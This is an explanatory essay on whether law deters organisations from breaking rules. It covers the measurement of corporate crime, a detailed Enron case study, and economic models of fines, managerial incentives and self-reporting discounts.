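# Does law deter organisations from breaking rules? Compliance, enforcement and the limits of prohibition

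## What it means for a law to deter an organisation

Governments forbid companies to fix prices, falsify accounts, pollute rivers or run dangerous workplaces, and they back these prohibitions with inspections and penalties. Deterrence is the part of this system that works by threat. A company is deterred when it passes up a profitable violation because it fears the consequences. The test of whether the threat works is how much less of the forbidden conduct occurs than would have occurred without the law. The number of statutes or compliance officers does not measure this reduction. Some companies respond to a law with symbolic compliance, meaning policies and offices that give the appearance of obedience without changing the conduct the law targets.

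For a prohibition to deter a company, its decision-makers have to know the rule, someone has to detect violations, and a penalty has to follow. The detection probability is the chance that an authority finds a given violation and acts on it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If one condition fails, the others may have little effect. For example, even an enormous fine for price-fixing does little to deter a cartel that nobody will ever discover. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review of the research, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) noted that offenders in practice face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm.

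A penalty can also deter organisations other than the one punished. If a regulator fines a paint manufacturer for dumping solvent, the effect on that manufacturer's later conduct is specific deterrence, and the effect on manufacturers that haven't been punished is general deterrence. Either can occur without the other. The fined firm may stop dumping while its competitors never hear of the case, or it may pay the fine and keep dumping while its competitors stop for fear of being fined.

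### Corporate crime and its sanctions

The usual definition of corporate crime, from the criminologist John Braithwaite (1984), is conduct by a company, or by employees acting for it, that the law forbids and can punish. The offence must be meant to benefit the company, so an employee who embezzles from it commits a white-collar crime but not a corporate one. Simpson and colleagues contrast embezzlement with the case of the head of tax at the conglomerate Tyco, who used the company's resources for its gain by back-dating transactions to avoid reporting a capital gain of $170 million. The distinction is less clear when a manager breaks the law for the firm and collects a bonus for the results.

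"Crime" in this sense covers more than criminal courts deal with. Criminal sanctions require a conviction, normally on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and carry the most stigma. Civil sanctions result from lawsuits, which governments as well as victims can bring, and require a lower standard of proof. Regulatory agencies can impose administrative sanctions, including warnings, orders and penalties, without a criminal trial. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) describes civil actions as mainly meant to compensate victims and regulatory ones as mainly meant to bring the violator back into compliance. Braithwaite's best-known proposal, responsive regulation, combines the instruments by starting with persuasion and escalating to punishment if the firm does not cooperate.

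American prosecutors also use deferred prosecution agreements, settlements in which they hold back or later drop charges if the company pays and reforms. Prosecutors and company lawyers negotiate these agreements in private, as Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) explains, and the company avoids both a guilty plea and a conviction.

### How companies differ from individual offenders

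A burglar plans the crime, commits it and serves the sentence, but in a company these roles fall to different people. One employee designs a product, another tests it, a third signs the safety form, and possibly none of them knows enough to recognise the violation, let alone has the intent that a prosecutor may need to prove. American law partly solves this problem by attributing to the company the crimes that its agents commit in the course of their employment. This can produce results that look odd. *White Collar Crime* (Sutherland, 1949) describes a case against car manufacturers in which the companies were convicted but all their directors and executives were acquitted.

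When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost. Lund and Sarin (2021) point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the fine may not affect the employees who committed the offence, and that the offence may have earned them promotion or higher pay. Shareholders could demand reforms, but many have too small a stake to scrutinise the company closely.

Companies can also influence the law itself. A company's lawyers and lobbyists defend it against particular charges, as a professional thief's lawyer does. In Sutherland's account, they also advise in advance on which methods are reasonably safe, and try to shape what the legislature enacts and how officials apply it. In one of his examples, representatives of large corporations went to the President about the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer agency, which had been active after the First World War. The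 President replaced some commissioners with others friendlier to business, and the agency dropped many complaints. In another example, fire insurers in Missouri agreed to pay a political boss, Pendergast, $750,000 to intervene in a dispute over rates. Pendergast went promptly to prison, but it took almost ten years to convict the companies, and they were only fined.

Companies can still be deterred. Sutherland thought the corporation came closer than any person to the "economic man" of theory, because it has accountants to work out the gains and a board on which one director's sentiments cancel another's, so one would expect it to respond to penalties more than a burglar does. He argued that the same calculation also leads companies to choose offences that are unlikely to be detected, hard to prove, and harmful to people too scattered to fight back. If he was right, a company under pressure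 may hide its violations without reducing them.

### Ways a law can work without fear

Some violations come from ignorance, and in these cases a law works by giving information. Managers learn the standard from the law, and they learn from an inspection or a warning letter where they fall short of it. A larger fine would do little to change the behaviour of a firm that had simply misread the rule.

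A law can also change what people think is decent. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won*, which concerns an offence committed by individuals, argues that deterrence can make people see an act as wrong, so that most come to avoid it and the police can concentrate on the few who do not. Sutherland doubted that business worked this way. He wrote that a businessman lost standing by violating the business code, and that the legal code mattered only where the two agreed. He cited Leonor Loree, a railway chairman who, according to an official complaint, bought shares in another railway knowing that his own company was about to buy them, and made $144,707. Loree handed over the profit when a suit was about to follow. After considerable publicity, the New York Chamber of Commerce elected him its president. This anecdote from the 1920s shows that breaking a law need not bring disgrace,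 but it cannot settle how norms operate in business now.

A related reason to comply is legitimacy, the sense that an authority is entitled to obedience. But Kluin and colleagues warn that managers who see regulation as overzealous or unfair may break rules out of defiance, in which case more oversight could produce more offending.

The remaining routes to deterrence depend on other people. Employees who know that a practice is illegal are more likely to report it, and officials can encourage this with leniency, meaning reduced or no punishment for an offender who reports first or cooperates. Customers and investors may turn away from a firm after a public sanction, so damage to its reputation adds to the formal penalty. Gatekeepers are outsiders, such as auditors, banks or law firms, whose approval a company needs and who could refuse it. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology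 of Regulation*, discuss a broader idea from criminology, the "capable guardian", who may discourage a violation merely by being present. In this theory, it matters both whether such people are able to step in and whether they are willing to, given what they might lose.

In practice these mechanisms are hard to distinguish. If violations fall after a new law, the cause may be fear of punishment, a clearer rule or more cautious auditors.

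### The measurement problem

Enforcement records include only the violations that somebody detected and acted on. To say whether a law deters, one would also need to know about the rest. Lund and Sarin point out that a rise in enforcement actions could mean that crime has risen or that the agency has become tougher.

The records can be badly misleading. Suppose firms commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors find 5 percent of them, or 50. The government then doubles the detection rate to 10 percent, and firms respond by reducing their violations to 700. Inspectors now find 70. Recorded violations have risen by 40 percent, while actual violations have fallen by 30 percent. Conversely, an agency that stops looking for violations will record few, however many firms commit.

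Surveys of victims partly solve this problem for burglary and assault. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviews roughly 160,000 people in 95,000 households about the crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. This works because people usually know when someone has robbed them. But customers of a cartel pay only a bit more, and may not find out for years that the sellers had agreed on the price. Employees can be surveyed, but those who answer may want to make their firm look good or may have a grievance.

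Lund and Sarin used indirect measures of misconduct: banks' reports of suspicious conduct by their own insiders, consumers' complaints about financial products, and tips from whistleblowers to the US securities regulator. All three rose during the 2010s, while corporate prosecutions declined, and Lund and Sarin infer that misconduct probably rose too. They concede that the increases could have other explanations, since large rewards were attracting whistleblowers and consumers were getting used to a new complaints office. But they note that complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016 while other kinds increased, which growing familiarity with the office would not by itself explain. This is a fair defence of the consumer complaints data, but it gives less support to the other two measures, and the evidence for an increase in crime remains suggestive.

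Calculating a corporate crime rate requires the number of potential offenders as well as the number of crimes. Companies merge, split and own one another, so the number of potential offenders depends on how they are counted, and a conglomerate with two hundred plants could be one or two hundred. *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) describes American crime data as spread across dozens of federal agencies and their counterparts in fifty states, in formats that suit each agency's needs. The Justice Department has opened a database, but it holds only significant cases resolved since the start of 2023, according to *Corporate Crime Database Act* (2023), a summary by Rep. Scanlon's office of a bill to create a fuller one. House members reintroduced the bill in July 2025.

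### The first counts

Edwin Sutherland, an American sociologist, drew attention to white-collar crime in a presidential address in 1939. Criminologists of his time explained crime largely by poverty and related problems, and they relied on police and prison statistics in which businessmen hardly appeared. Sutherland responded by examining the decisions of courts and commissions against the 70 largest American industrial and mercantile corporations. *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (Sutherland, 1945) gave a first count of 547 adverse decisions under four types of law, with at least one against every firm and 9 percent made by criminal courts.

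The 1949 book followed the firms for an average of about 45 years. It found 980 decisions, an average of 14 per company, and 97.1 percent of the firms had two or more. Criminal courts made only 158 of the decisions, while administrative commissions made 361.

The lawyer and sociologist Paul Tappan had objected in 1947 that most of this was not crime, because no criminal court had established intent or applied the criminal standard of proof. Sutherland thought the procedure did not change the nature of the act, and that business had used its influence to get the gentler procedure. The dispute affected what his book could print. Sutherland's preface gives scholarly reasons for leaving out the companies' names, but *The publication event of the decade*, an essay on the book's history, reports that the publisher's lawyers insisted on it because they feared lawsuits over the word "crime". Criminal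 courts had made only a minority of the decisions in the book.

Tappan had a point about the word, but using his rule to collect data would exclude nearly every case. In a newer American database of 10,812 federal cases against companies from 1996 onwards, Simpson found that fewer than 5 percent were criminal. Among the environmental and competition cases, 42 out of 7,988 were criminal.

Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager published the next large count in 1980. They gathered the administrative, civil and criminal actions that some two dozen federal agencies took against 477 of the largest American manufacturers in 1975 and 1976. Of these firms, 300 faced at least one action, and those 300 faced an average of 4.8 each. More than 40 percent of the 477 were repeat violators. Large companies faced a disproportionate share of the actions, as did the oil, car and drug industries. Clinard and Yeager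 thought that their sources missed at least a third of the government's actions.

Sutherland's firms averaged about 0.3 adverse decisions a year, and Clinard and Yeager's about 1.5 actions. Clinard and Yeager counted actions that agencies had opened, whereas Sutherland counted only decisions against a firm. By 1975 there were also federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies that had not existed in 1949. For both reasons, the higher figure does not necessarily mean that corporate conduct had become five times worse.

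Both counts show that law-breaking was common among large, respectable companies and that many of them broke the law again. Sutherland went further, writing that no official procedure had been very effective in reforming the offenders or deterring other businessmen. The repeat decisions are some evidence against strong specific deterrence, although a large firm has many opportunities to break a rule over 45 years. His figures provide no evidence about general deterrence, because they offer no comparison with what the same firms would have done without the law.

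### Kinds of evidence

Later researchers have mostly tried to supply that comparison or to find the violations missing from the records. Some compare whole groups, such as states with different penalties, and others ask individuals how likely they think punishment is. Tyler notes in a 2024 paper for NSI, a research firm, that researchers who compare groups often assume a rational actor without measuring anyone's judgement of the risk. Studies of individuals do measure it, but a company's decision may not resemble one manager's answer to a questionnaire.

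| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | Reconstruct one company's conduct from documents and testimony | How a violation came about and who could have stopped it, but not how common it is |
| Studies of individuals | Compare people's estimates of risk with what they do, or say they would do | Whether people who expect punishment hold back |
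| Randomised trial | Assign an intervention, such as an inspection, by lot | Whether the intervention caused a change; rarely feasible for prison or very large fines |
| Natural experiment | Study a change that they did not control and that affected some actors and not others | The effect of a real change in law or enforcement, provided the two groups were otherwise on the same path |
| Estimates of hidden violations | Infer the undetected share from events that expose more than usual | A rough size for what the records miss, dependent on the assumptions |
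| Enforcement records | Count cases, penalties and repeat offenders | What the authorities did and to whom |
| Interviews | Ask managers and inspectors about their work | How people understand the rules and what reasons they give, which may flatter them |
| Pooled analysis | Convert many studies' results to a common scale, the effect size, and average them | Whether a finding holds across studies; weak studies still make a weak average |

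## Enron: how a company broke laws already in force

Enron, a Houston energy company, owned pipelines and power plants and ran a large business trading gas and electricity contracts. When it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, it was the seventh largest publicly traded company in the United States. Only months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Enron Collapse*, it had been widely regarded as one of the country's best managed firms. In the weeks before the filing, it admitted that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. The law already forbade companies to publish misleading accounts, and Enron had an auditor, an experienced board and a federal regulator, so the case shows in unusual detail how a prohibition can fail.

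Much of that detail comes from a committee of Enron's own board. Its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) drew on more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 65 people. The committee could not compel anyone to talk, and Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer at the centre of the affair, declined to answer most questions. Winokur had been a director throughout, so he left the other two to judge the board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had subpoena power, judged the directors more harshly in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

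### Profits booked early and debts moved out

Enron used mark-to-market accounting, which is often legal, for many of its contracts and investments. It recorded them at their estimated current value and reported any increase as profit at once. If Enron expected a contract to earn $5 million a year for ten years, it could report most of the $50 million in the year it signed. It would then have little left to report in the other nine years unless it signed more contracts, and it would have to report a loss if the estimate proved too high.

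Enron sometimes achieved the same result by renaming a payment. One partnership owed Enron a management fee every year until 2003, and Enron could count the fee as income only as it did the work. In March 1998, Enron had 80 percent of the fee renamed a "required payment". The amount due stayed the same, but Enron immediately reported $25.7 million in income. Powers and his colleagues doubted that the rules allowed this.

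Enron's new projects took years to produce cash, but borrowing more to fund them would have endangered the credit rating its trading business depended on. It therefore moved projects and their debts into separate partnerships. Accounting rules let a company leave such a "special purpose entity" off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it and had money at risk worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets.

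Chewco failed this test. Enron set it up in 1997 to buy a pension fund's $383 million share in an investment partnership, and it needed about $11.5 million from outsiders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, and an associate put in $125,000. Barclays Bank lent the rest under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an owner's investment. Barclays then demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which meant that amount was not at risk. When Enron put the partnership on its books in 2001, it had to add $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and cut its 1998 profit of $703 million by $133 million.

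In 1999 the board let Fastow run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, to do business with Enron. Late that year Enron sold them seven assets just before quarters ended, and it later bought back five. In one deal LJM1 paid $11.3 million for a 13 percent stake in a troubled power project in Brazil. Enron then claimed that it no longer controlled the project, which allowed it to mark a related gas contract to market and report $65 million of income. Two years later it bought the stake back for $14.4 million, although the stake had probably lost value. One employee said Fastow had told her that Enron would buy it back if no other buyer appeared. If she was right, LJM1 had never taken on the risk and Enron should not have reported the income. Skilling, Enron's president at the time of the sale, gave a more innocent explanation.

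### How a loss disappeared

The Raptors, four entities that Enron created with LJM2 in 2000, did the most to inflate its profits. They were meant to "hedge" Enron's investments. In a normal hedge, an outsider takes a fee and promises to pay if an investment falls in value. The first Raptor made such promises, but almost all it had to pay with was Enron's own shares and rights to more of them. LJM2 invested $30 million in it and got $41 million back before the hedging began.

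Enron's holding in a technology company, Avici Systems, shows how this worked. Avici's shares peaked at $162.50 on 3 August 2000 and had fallen to $95 by 30 September, when the quarter ended. Around 15 September, with the price at $95.50, Enron and the Raptor agreed that the Raptor would cover any fall, and they dated the agreement 3 August. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that Enron held one million shares. Counting from the peak, its accounts for the quarter would look like this:

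| $ million | No agreement | Agreement dated 15 September | Agreement dated 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the shares | −67.5 | −67.5 | −67.5 |
| Payment the Raptor owes Enron | 0 | +0.5 | +67.5 |
| Effect on reported profit | −67.5 | −67.0 | 0 |

The agreement offset nearly $75 million of losses. Powers and colleagues found an administrative reason for giving many such deals the same date, but no direct evidence of why Enron chose the day Avici's share price hit its record.

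The Raptor could pay only by giving up Enron shares, so Enron was insuring itself and no outsider had absorbed the loss. Accounting rules generally forbid a company from counting a rise in its own share price as profit, and the Raptors let Enron do roughly that. From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

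The scheme could work only while Enron's shares held their value. By March 2001 the shares and the investments had fallen, and the Raptors were $504 million short. Managers promised the Raptors more Enron stock, apparently without telling the board, and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. Enron closed the Raptors in September. On 16 October it announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Most of the equity cut corrected a separate accounting error involving the Raptors.

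### The rules already in force

Federal securities law prohibited companies from making untrue statements of material fact or leaving out facts that investors needed to avoid being misled. A regulation required them to disclose an executive's material interest in any transaction above $60,000 and, where practicable, the amount of that interest. Enron disclosed that its finance chief had an interest in the LJM partnerships, but not that he had made at least $30 million from them.

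Strictly following accounting rules was not a complete defence. In 1969 a federal appeals court had held that the critical test was whether accounts "as a whole fairly present" a company's position.

Enron's own code of conduct also barred employees from profiting from firms that did business with the company, unless the chief executive found that this would not harm Enron. In March 2000 Fastow, Kopper and several other employees secretly bought into one of the LJM1 deals. Fastow's family foundation put in $25,000 and received $4.5 million about two months later. Each of these employees had certified in writing that they complied with the code.

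### How the safeguards failed

The board had in effect waived the code for Fastow's role in the partnerships, on condition that other executives review each deal. The review was weak, and approval forms came with the boxes already ticked. One question was whether any third party had told Enron that the deal was unfair, so a deal that no outsider had examined would pass. A board committee was supposed to check what Fastow earned from the partnerships, but nobody asked him for the figure until October 2001, after the press had taken an interest.

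The directors knew more than they later implied. The Senate subcommittee found that in February 1999 they had heard that Enron's accounting practices "push limits". Notes from the May 2000 meeting on the first Raptor record that it "does not transfer economic risk". The subcommittee concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. Powers and Troubh put more weight on what managers had withheld, but also faulted the directors for not asking questions.

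Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was the gatekeeper best placed to object. It charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM deals, on top of its audit fees, so it was checking structures it had helped to design. In February 2001 an internal e-mail raised concerns about how Enron disclosed the deals. A week later the partner in charge told the directors that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures for adequacy. Andersen's files also contain two versions of a memo about a device that kept a Raptor loss out of the 2000 accounts. According to the original, the Houston team had consulted two partners in Chicago, and a version dated 12 October 2001 adds that those partners had advised against the device. The addition may be an honest correction or, since Andersen expected an investigation by then, an attempt to protect itself.

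Vinson & Elkins, Enron's outside law firm, drafted many of the deals and advised on what to disclose. Banks lent to the partnerships, and affiliates of several banks invested in them. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that Enron may also have disguised bank loans as energy trades to hide how much it owed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies, had not reviewed any of Enron's financial statements since 1998, according to Accountancy Age's *US Senate slams SEC over Enron*, and had exempted the company from some accounting requirements. Senator Joseph Lieberman, quoted by CNN Money (2002), said the agency had left the search for fraud largely to auditors and boards. Enron's board was in turn relying on Andersen and the lawyers. In *Financial Oversight of Enron*, Lieberman's Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs also counted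 Wall Street's stock analysts and the credit rating agencies among the watchdogs that had failed.

### Who raised the alarm

Several people saw the problem early. Vincent Kaminski, Enron's head of research, said that he had advised against the forerunner of the Raptors in 1999, partly because it depended on Enron stock. In early 2000 his group put the chance that it would default at 68 percent. That March Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, took concerns about LJM to Skilling. McMahon said he told Skilling that Fastow was pressing employees who negotiated against the partnerships, though Skilling partly disputed this account. In September 2000 Stuart Zisman, an Enron lawyer, warned in a memo that the Raptors might make it look as if Enron was "cooking" its books, though he told colleagues that he did not know whether anyone was misusing them. In March 2001 a *Fortune* article questioned Enron's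 opaque accounts.

The best-known warning came from Sherron Watkins, an Enron accountant who had worked for Andersen. In August 2001, just after Skilling resigned as chief executive, she wrote to Kenneth Lay, the chairman, that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay took her seriously, but he and Enron's general counsel asked Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the deals, to investigate. They also agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice. On 15 October, the day before Enron announced its losses, the firm reported that no wider investigation was needed. All these people except the journalist had taken their concerns to colleagues or the auditor, so the organisations that had approved the deals were left to decide whether to act.

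### The trials

Fastow pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy in 2004 and received six years in prison. In May 2006 a jury convicted Lay of conspiracy and fraud, and Skilling on 19 counts, including securities fraud and lying to auditors. Lay died that July, before sentencing, and a judge vacated his conviction because he could no longer appeal. Skilling received just over 24 years. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected one of the prosecution's theories, that Skilling had deprived Enron of his "honest services", because that offence covered only bribes and kickbacks. His convictions stood, but in 2013 a judge reduced his sentence to 14 years.

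Andersen's trial concerned documents, and no jury decided whether its audits were criminal. The firm's policy was to keep the key papers behind an audit and discard drafts and notes. On 9 October 2001 one of its lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable", as Mondaq recounts in *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. She and a partner then repeatedly reminded staff to follow the policy, and the Enron team destroyed files. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict because the judge had not properly told the jury that it could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The reversal did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and it came too late to help the firm, which, as Hasnas notes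 in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, no longer existed as a business.

### Broken rules or clever compliance

Enron can look like a company that obeyed the letter of bad rules. The 3 percent test was so permissive that if Kopper had found a genuine investor with $11.5 million, Enron might lawfully have kept some $700 million of debt off its balance sheet. Fastow had first planned to run Chewco himself, until lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Kopper took his place because he was too junior for that requirement to apply. The disclosure rule changed only whose name was on the deal. As late as October 2001, Vinson & Elkins called the accounting "creative and aggressive" but reported that nobody thought it technically wrong.

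But much of Enron's conduct did not comply even with these permissive rules. Chewco missed the 3 percent threshold, the filings left out what Fastow earned, and the convictions for securities fraud rested on long-established law. The evidence therefore suggests that Enron broke the rules rather than cleverly complying with them, although the permissive rules help to explain why so many professionals approved. On this view the main failure was enforcement, since nobody with the power to stop Enron looked closely. Congress addressed both the permissive rules and the weak enforcement in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002.

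Chewco also fits poorly with the idea of a company that weighs gains against penalties. Enron had every reason to find the missing $11.5 million, and Powers and colleagues could not establish whether it failed to do so because of carelessness or because of employees' private interests. Kopper and his associate eventually made more than $10 million from Chewco, at Enron's expense.

We cannot tell from this case whether a stricter SEC would have stopped Fastow. No document shows how likely he thought he was to be caught, and we cannot observe what he would have done if the SEC had inspected Enron. The case also does not show how common such frauds were. Enron's came to light because its share price fell, and a company whose shares kept rising could have hidden its losses for longer. Andersen's collapse later gave researchers one way to estimate how many frauds stay hidden, because it forced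 all its clients to hire new auditors.

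## The theory of penalties, and why firms complicate it

The standard theory of penalties comes from the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as an ordinary choice. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of his 1968 paper, a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Criminals may have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain or lose.

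In the simplest version, where the offender neither likes nor dislikes risk, an offence pays when the gain G is larger than the expected penalty. With p for the detection probability and F for the penalty, the condition is:

G > p × F

Suppose a chemical company can save $90 million by falsifying its emissions data, and has a one in three chance of being caught and punished. If the fine is $90 million, the company's expected penalty is only a third of that, or $30 million. The fine has to exceed $270 million to make the violation unprofitable.

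Becker wanted to minimise the total cost of crime to society, including the harm, the police and courts, and the punishments themselves. He therefore based fines on the harm an offence does, h, rather than on the offender's gain. If conviction were certain and cost nothing, the right fine would equal the harm. Since many offenders escape, the fine has to be the harm divided by the chance of punishment, or h/p. If the hidden pollution does $150 million of harm and has a one-in-three chance of being punished, the fine should be $450 million. That fine deters a company that would save $90 million by polluting, but not one that would save $200 million. In this theory the second company should go ahead, because it gains more than others lose.

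The expected penalty is the same whether a third of offenders pay $300 million or one in a hundred pays $10 billion. Because inspectors cost money and fines raise it, Becker concluded that a government should employ very few inspectors and set enormous fines if offenders are neutral or averse to risk. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionate increase in the penalty, so for them more than minimal policing is worth its cost.

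### Fines larger than the company

A more basic problem with enormous fines is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, called this the "deterrence trap". His example is a company worth $10 million that can gain $1 million from a crime with an 8 percent risk of being caught. Deterring the crime would require a fine of $12.5 million, but that threatens the company no more than a fine of $10 million would. Prison can still deter a person who cannot pay a fine, but a company cannot be imprisoned.

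If the chemical company has assets of $200 million, it expects to lose at most $67 million from any fine, which is less than the $90 million it saves. Only better detection would deter it, and the chance of punishment would have to rise above 45 percent.

Coffee expected the trap to be common because corporate crimes are often lucrative and easy to hide. A $50,000 bribe may win a $50 million contract. He thought economists' interest in price-fixing had misled them, because price-fixing involves several firms and many employees who know about it, which makes it relatively hard to conceal. A single firm can more easily hide the fact that its product is dangerous, and its customers may never connect their illness with the product.

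Even a fine the company can pay may hurt employees and others who had no part in the offence, and Coffee thought this made judges reluctant to impose severe fines. The law may also set a low maximum. The Stanford Graduate School of Business paper *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* gives the example of PG&E, a Californian utility that pleaded guilty to causing deaths in a fire and paid the maximum fine of $3.4 million, less than $42,000 for each death.

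Coffee examined a proposal for an "equity fine", which the company pays in newly issued shares. This reduces the value of the existing shares but leaves the company with its cash, so wages and payments to suppliers are safer. The fine can also exceed the company's available cash, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future. But it still falls on shareholders, few of whom will have known about the falsified data.

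### Managers decide and shareholders pay

Now suppose the chemical company is rich enough to pay a fine of $300 million. Breaking the law would save it $90 million but lose it $100 million on average, so it should obey. But a manager makes the decision, and she will receive a $5 million bonus if her division meets its profit target. She sees a 2 percent risk of dismissal, disgrace or prison, which would be as bad for her as losing $50 million. Her expected loss is $1 million, so she expects to gain $4 million from a decision that costs the shareholders $10 million on average.

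Doubling the corporate fine does not change her calculation unless it leads the company to change her incentives. Deterring her would require a personal risk above 10 percent or a bonus below $1 million.

Employees can break the law without being greedy or believing that the crime is good for the company. Coffee imagines a middle manager whose head office demands 15 percent more profit, leaves the method to him and will look only at the result. He faces a 50 percent risk of losing his job if he misses the target, and a 40 percent risk that the authorities will catch the company if he breaks the law to meet it. Coffee also cites role-playing experiments in which businessmen took bigger risks in small groups than alone, and cases in which employees hid bad results out of loyalty to their plant or project.

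Economists answered that a high enough fine would make the company want to police its own managers, which it can do by dismissing them, cutting their pay or auditing their work. Coffee doubted that this would suffice, because managers can hide misconduct from their employer too, and a company that cannot be fined heavily enough has little reason to look for it. Kopper profited from Chewco at Enron's expense, which shows how far an employee's interests can diverge from the company's.

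When the violation is profitable for shareholders as well, tying managers' pay closely to shareholders' interests makes things worse. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, model a manager who divides effort between a useful activity and a harmful one and receives a small share of the profits. With no fine, the harm in their numerical example is 9.00. A modest fine on the company reduces it to 7.65, partly because the manager's share is now worth less, so he makes less effort. The shareholders respond by raising his share from 0.40 to 0.42 percent. He then works harder at both activities, and the harm rises to 8.17, undoing more than a third of the fine's effect.

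Fining the manager directly would make him bear the whole penalty, but shareholders can undo this by promising to pay the fine for him. In one version of the example, he faces a fine of 0.04, twice his normal pay. Winning back his cooperation with a larger share of profits would cost shareholders 0.44, which is far too expensive, while promising to pay the fine costs them 0.04. Such promises, known as indemnities, are routine in executives' contracts, as is insurance. Delaware law excludes deliberate crimes from this insurance, but Admati and colleagues note that the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, and most cases settle before one. They conclude that criminal liability for leaders may be the strongest deterrent, because neither an insurer nor an employer can serve a prison sentence for them, though prosecutors find it hard to obtain convictions.

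Boards are supposed to supervise managers, but directors' pay can create the same problem. Armour, Gordon and Min argue in *Short Changing Compliance* that paying directors in shares weakens their incentive to monitor whether the company obeys the law.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that a higher fine can make a company police its employees less, contrary to what the economists' answer to Coffee assumed. Monitoring prevents some crimes, but it also uncovers others and produces evidence that prosecutors can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not monitoring.

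Suppose that, without monitoring, a company's employees will commit ten violations, each doing $1.2 million of harm. The authorities find 10 percent of violations, so the h/p formula gives a fine of $12 million for each one they find. Monitoring would reduce the violations to six but raise the chance that the authorities learn of each one to 30 percent.

| | Violations | Chance of punishment | Fine for each ($ million) | Total the company expects to pay ($ million) |
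|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | 12 | 12.0 |
| Monitoring, same fine | 6 | 30% | 12 | 21.6 |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 6 | 30% | 4 | 7.2 |

If the fine stayed the same, the company would pay $9.6 million more after preventing four violations. If the fine fell to $4 million, the company would pay $4.8 million less, which equals the harm that monitoring prevents. The lower fine is still the harm from each violation divided by the chance of punishment, which is now higher.

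*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends a high penalty with reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that does all three should still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If good behaviour brought complete immunity, companies would no longer bear the cost of the harm their business does, and would do too much of that business. The threat of a higher fine also makes a company's promise to report crimes more believable to its employees, who know that a company is tempted to keep quiet once it has found one. Arlen and Kraakman thought that the American sentencing guidelines of 1991, which reduce fines for companies with compliance programmes, had the right general form but did not give adequate incentives.

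Discounts for self-reporting can also save public money. If the chemical company stays silent, it has a one-in-three chance of paying $300 million, an expected penalty of $100 million. If the government offers to accept slightly less than $100 million from any company that confesses, a guilty company will take the offer. A company deciding whether to offend still faces almost the same expected penalty, and investigators have one fewer case to find. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out this argument in 1994. In this example it supports a discount of about two thirds, but a much larger discount would make the offence cheaper.

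### How discounts can make misconduct pay

Admati and colleagues concentrate on this danger. A company joins a voluntary programme only if it expects to be better off, so any discount that attracts companies also raises the profit from breaking the law. In their model, if a company has only one opportunity to offend, discounts for reporting or for compliance programmes never reduce the harm and may increase it.

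When misconduct continues for years, discounting fines for companies that accept a compliance programme has two opposing effects. Earlier detection shortens the misconduct, but the smaller fine leads the company to do more of it while it lasts. In the numerical example, a company that accepts the programme raises its chance of detection in each period from 40 to 60 percent and gets 40 percent off the fine. The table shows the expected harm, on the model's own scale, for three levels of the basic fine.

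| Share of the profit from misconduct that the full fine takes | No programme | Voluntary programme with discount | Same programme, compulsory, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 7.12 | 8.66 | 5.12 |
| One third | 13.13 | 10.85 | 9.43 |
| One sixth | 15.55 | 15.55 (the company declines) | 11.18 |

In the first row, the programme cuts the expected duration of the misconduct by a third, but the company commits almost three times as much in each period. The discount helps only in the second row, where a higher fine would help more. The results for self-reporting are similar. With the highest fine, a 50 percent discount leads the company to offend for two periods and then confess, and the expected harm rises from 7.91 to 9.22. A 90 percent discount raises it to 11.64.

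Admati and her colleagues chose these figures' parameters as an illustration, so the figures show that discounts can backfire, but not how often. The model also leaves out the money that self-reporting saves investigators. In every row the fine is below the profit, so the company would offend with or without the discount. Arlen was instead considering employees who commit crimes that their company would rather prevent. A discount makes much less sense for a company whose business model is the crime than for one trying to catch a dishonest salesman, and prosecutors often cannot tell at first which kind of company they are dealing with.

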